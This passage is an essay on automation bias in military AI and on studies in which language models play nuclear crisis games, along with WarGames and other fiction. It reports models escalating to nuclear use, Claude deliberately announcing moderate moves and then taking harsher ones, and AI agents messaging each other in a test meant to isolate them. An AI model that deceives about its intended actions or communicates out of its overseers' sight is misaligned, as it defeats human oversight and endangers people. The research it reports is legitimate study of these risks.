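Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to reject good automated advice. The opposite tendency, automation bias, causes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong alert. Automation bias is a serious problem for any rule that requires human approval, because an officer who always accepts the computer's recommendation satisfies the rule without adding any protection.

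Lauren Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice could be wrong.

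The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the civilians followed wrong AI advice 9 per cent of the time.

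The researchers think that military training and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. A simpler explanation for part of it is that the civilians had more reason to take advice, because they were doing little better than guessing. In practice rounds, they identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. An officer facing a missile alarm may be more like the civilians than the cadets, since nobody has practised on a real attack.

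The study also cites a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software may therefore not solve the problem. American officers in 1979 and 1980 were used to possible threats that turned out to be nothing, so they had little reason to trust the displays blindly. An officer whose warning program had been right for ten years would have had much less practice at doubting it.

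The number of decisions also matters. Before 2026, an American corps using Maven, a system that combines battlefield data and identifies targets, needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Arab News reports that Israeli analysts went from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran, has said that humans will always make the final decisions and that AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but a person with seconds to decide cannot do the checking that used to take hours.

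Accounts differ on how empty approval has become in practice. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers gave only cursory checks to targets from an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the number of errors reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, responsibility lay higher up, with whoever set that level. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, told Arab News that people remain responsible when they use AI but feel that responsibility less, which may make them more willing to use force. Wiener had made a similar prediction about the people who would push the buttons in an atomic war.

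### Language models as national leaders

The false alarms were errors in detecting what was happening. Since 2023, researchers have been testing how AI chooses a response when it is given an account of the situation. Most of them use large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can answer questions and hold a conversation.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as the leaders of invented countries, while another model described the consequences of their actions. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare.

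Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate experiment with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against one another and against themselves. Each player led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They picked from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's 1965 "escalation ladder".

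In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland. After one side used tactical weapons, the other backed down only 18 per cent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that Payne had added to imitate accidents. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the player affected learned that it was an accident. Some reports have misunderstood this rule. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, treats the accidents in 86 per cent of games as evidence that the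 models went further than their own reasoning justified. But Payne's program generated the accidents at random, and with about 13 nuclear-level moves in a typical game, chance alone would produce at least one in roughly half to nearly nine-tenths of games.

Payne's scoring also affects the results. Territory moves towards the player who takes the more extreme action, in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a player who gains enough territory wins outright. Both sides lose forces when they fight, but the score does not count dead civilians. Under these rules a nuclear war can be won, and any concession gives up territory. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under identical rules. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost every one it played against another model. When a deadline made defeat certain, it used tactical nuclear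 weapons in every game. He takes this as a warning that a model which seems safe in one test may not be safe in another. He also admits that 21 games are too few to establish every finding.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result by leaving out the goal. Their AI players, Red and Blue, had nuclear weapons and an old border dispute. In the first version, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had extra tactical weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Then the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

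League and Dawson suspect that the objective causes the escalation. Others blame the training texts, which contain a lot of Cold War strategy and little about how crises were defused. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they do not claim to have settled the question.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models very simple questions. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises, and put 9,514 versions of them to each model five times. In the crisis scenarios, the model advised a real country on whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of the answers recommended a nuclear option, nearly always a threat. Each model recommended nuclear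 use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

The answers depended heavily on the country. Across all models, the nuclear share was 31 per cent when the country was North Korea and about 10 per cent when it was the United States. This may be bias, or it may reflect real differences in how much countries rely on nuclear threats. The study has no human answers for comparison. Four of its seven authors work for Scale AI, the company with the Thunderforge planning contract. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI says AI should not make nuclear decisions but should "augment" human judgement, and it sells AI for that purpose.

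*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game in which launching always wins. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, that country's leaders expect to win, and the enemy cannot retaliate. Touchent tested nine models 30 times in each combination of three situations and four languages. Five of the models launched nearly every time.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which gives a rough idea of how much the set-up matters.

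| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose or advised nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | Every game |
| Touchent | Advise a country that cannot suffer retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

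These figures measure slightly different things. A game in Payne's study has about 31 moves, counting both sides, so even a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each move would lead to it in nearly half of the games. Game length accounts for some of the gap between Jensen's result and Payne's, and the rules and goals presumably account for most of the rest. None of the rates is a forecast of what a model would do if a government consulted it in a real crisis.

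The consistency of the models' answers may matter more for military use. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. In 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In June 1980, NORAD found its faulty chip by running the equipment in the same configuration until the false warning returned. An officer who asks a language model the same question again may get a different answer even if no part has failed. If the answer stays the same, he has learned little, because it comes from the same source. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also the one that recommended nuclear use most often.

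None of these studies tested whether a model would believe a false alarm, so they are not direct evidence of whether AI would have recognised the Moon. They do show that AI advice in a crisis may depend heavily on how the question is worded. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at Princeton, as saying that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short. That is also when they would be least able to ask the question in several ways.

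### What WarGames changed

The clearest case of fiction influencing policy on military computers is the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a computer at NORAD and starts a simulated war. The computer cannot tell the simulation from a real war, and the Air Force has given it control of the missiles because too many launch officers refused to turn their keys in a test. At the last moment it plays through every possible nuclear war, finds that nobody wins, and stops.

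According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the weekend it opened. A few days later, in a meeting about other matters, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the President thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government computers and telecommunications. It gave a leading role to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Members of Congress disliked giving such an agency power over civilian computers, and a 1987 law took much of that power away.

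The directive dealt with computer break-ins. The film's more frightening idea, a computer in charge of the missiles, led to no directive, and the United States had no such computer. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation whom the screenwriters consulted, had warned in 1967 of the weakness the film made famous: people could get at secrets on computers shared over telephone lines. The government largely ignored such warnings for sixteen years, until *WarGames* interested a President who could ask a general about one of them.

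People still use *WarGames* to talk about AI and nuclear weapons. Payne announced his results in a post called *Shall we play a game?* (2026), after the computer's best-known line, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* ends its report on them with a summary of the film's plot. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, mentions the film along with the Soviet Dead Hand and Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

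AM is not on Vaddi's list. Ellison's story seems to have had little influence on the policy debate, though that is hard to prove. Engineers could investigate the question Reagan asked Vessey. "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" would not have led a President to ask a question they could investigate, because the danger in the story is a computer's hatred of people.

### Hatred and ordinary failure

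Some critics think imaginary catastrophes do harm by drawing attention away from real ones. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that the technology industry is too busy imagining doomsdays to notice a real scare between two nuclear powers.

In a November 2026 opinion article for Common Dreams, the writer wonders whether the military AI systems of rival countries will communicate secretly and override the safeguards on nuclear weapons, which is close to the plot of *Colossus*. The writer also states that Maven was "the decision-maker" in the bombing of the girls' school in Minab, though the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI there. A reader who pictures a machine choosing the school is unlikely to ask who should have corrected the outdated information about the building.

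The fear that enemy armies' computers might secretly communicate is less far-fetched than it was in 1967. In July 2026, AI agents exchanged messages during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated from one another, though they all worked for one company rather than for opposing armies.

The argument for fiction is that officials can neglect a risk for years because nobody outside a small group can picture it. *WarGames* supports this, as does a Pentagon official's decision to send *Red Alert* to an entire scientific committee. But both stories, unlike Ellison's, depend on a mechanism that somebody could check.

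People can worry about a machine's failures without fearing its malice. In a survey by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets who agreed that they worried about the dangers of AI outnumbered those who disagreed by 36 percentage points, compared with 16 points among civilians. But the cadets firmly rejected the idea that AI is "sinister", while slightly more civilians accepted it than rejected it. Kahn and colleagues did not ask about films, so the survey cannot show where either group got its ideas.

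Payne's results do not clearly support either side of this argument. At the higher levels of escalation, Claude announced a moderate step and then took a harsher one in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves. It did so deliberately, to win, and in that respect it resembles AM more than the faulty chip of 1980. But the models discussed nuclear weapons as tools, with no sign of AM's hatred, and mostly pursued the advantage that the game rewarded. They are closer to the machine Wiener worried about, which wins on points, than to the one in Ellison's story.

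Fiction may also affect military AI because language models learn from what people have written. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it was already winning, launched a strike in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test, he kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. In Japanese it also mentioned the moral cost of the strike and the millions of lives lost, neither of which was in the prompt.

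He suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims, and cites *Godzilla*, *Barefoot Gen*, *Akira* and *Grave of the Fireflies* as examples. *Grave of the Fireflies* is about the firebombing of Kobe, so it fits less well. There are other reasons to be cautious. No model mentioned Hiroshima, and the same Claude model also stopped launching in French when it was already winning. Changing the language made almost no difference for the models that launched nearly every time in English.
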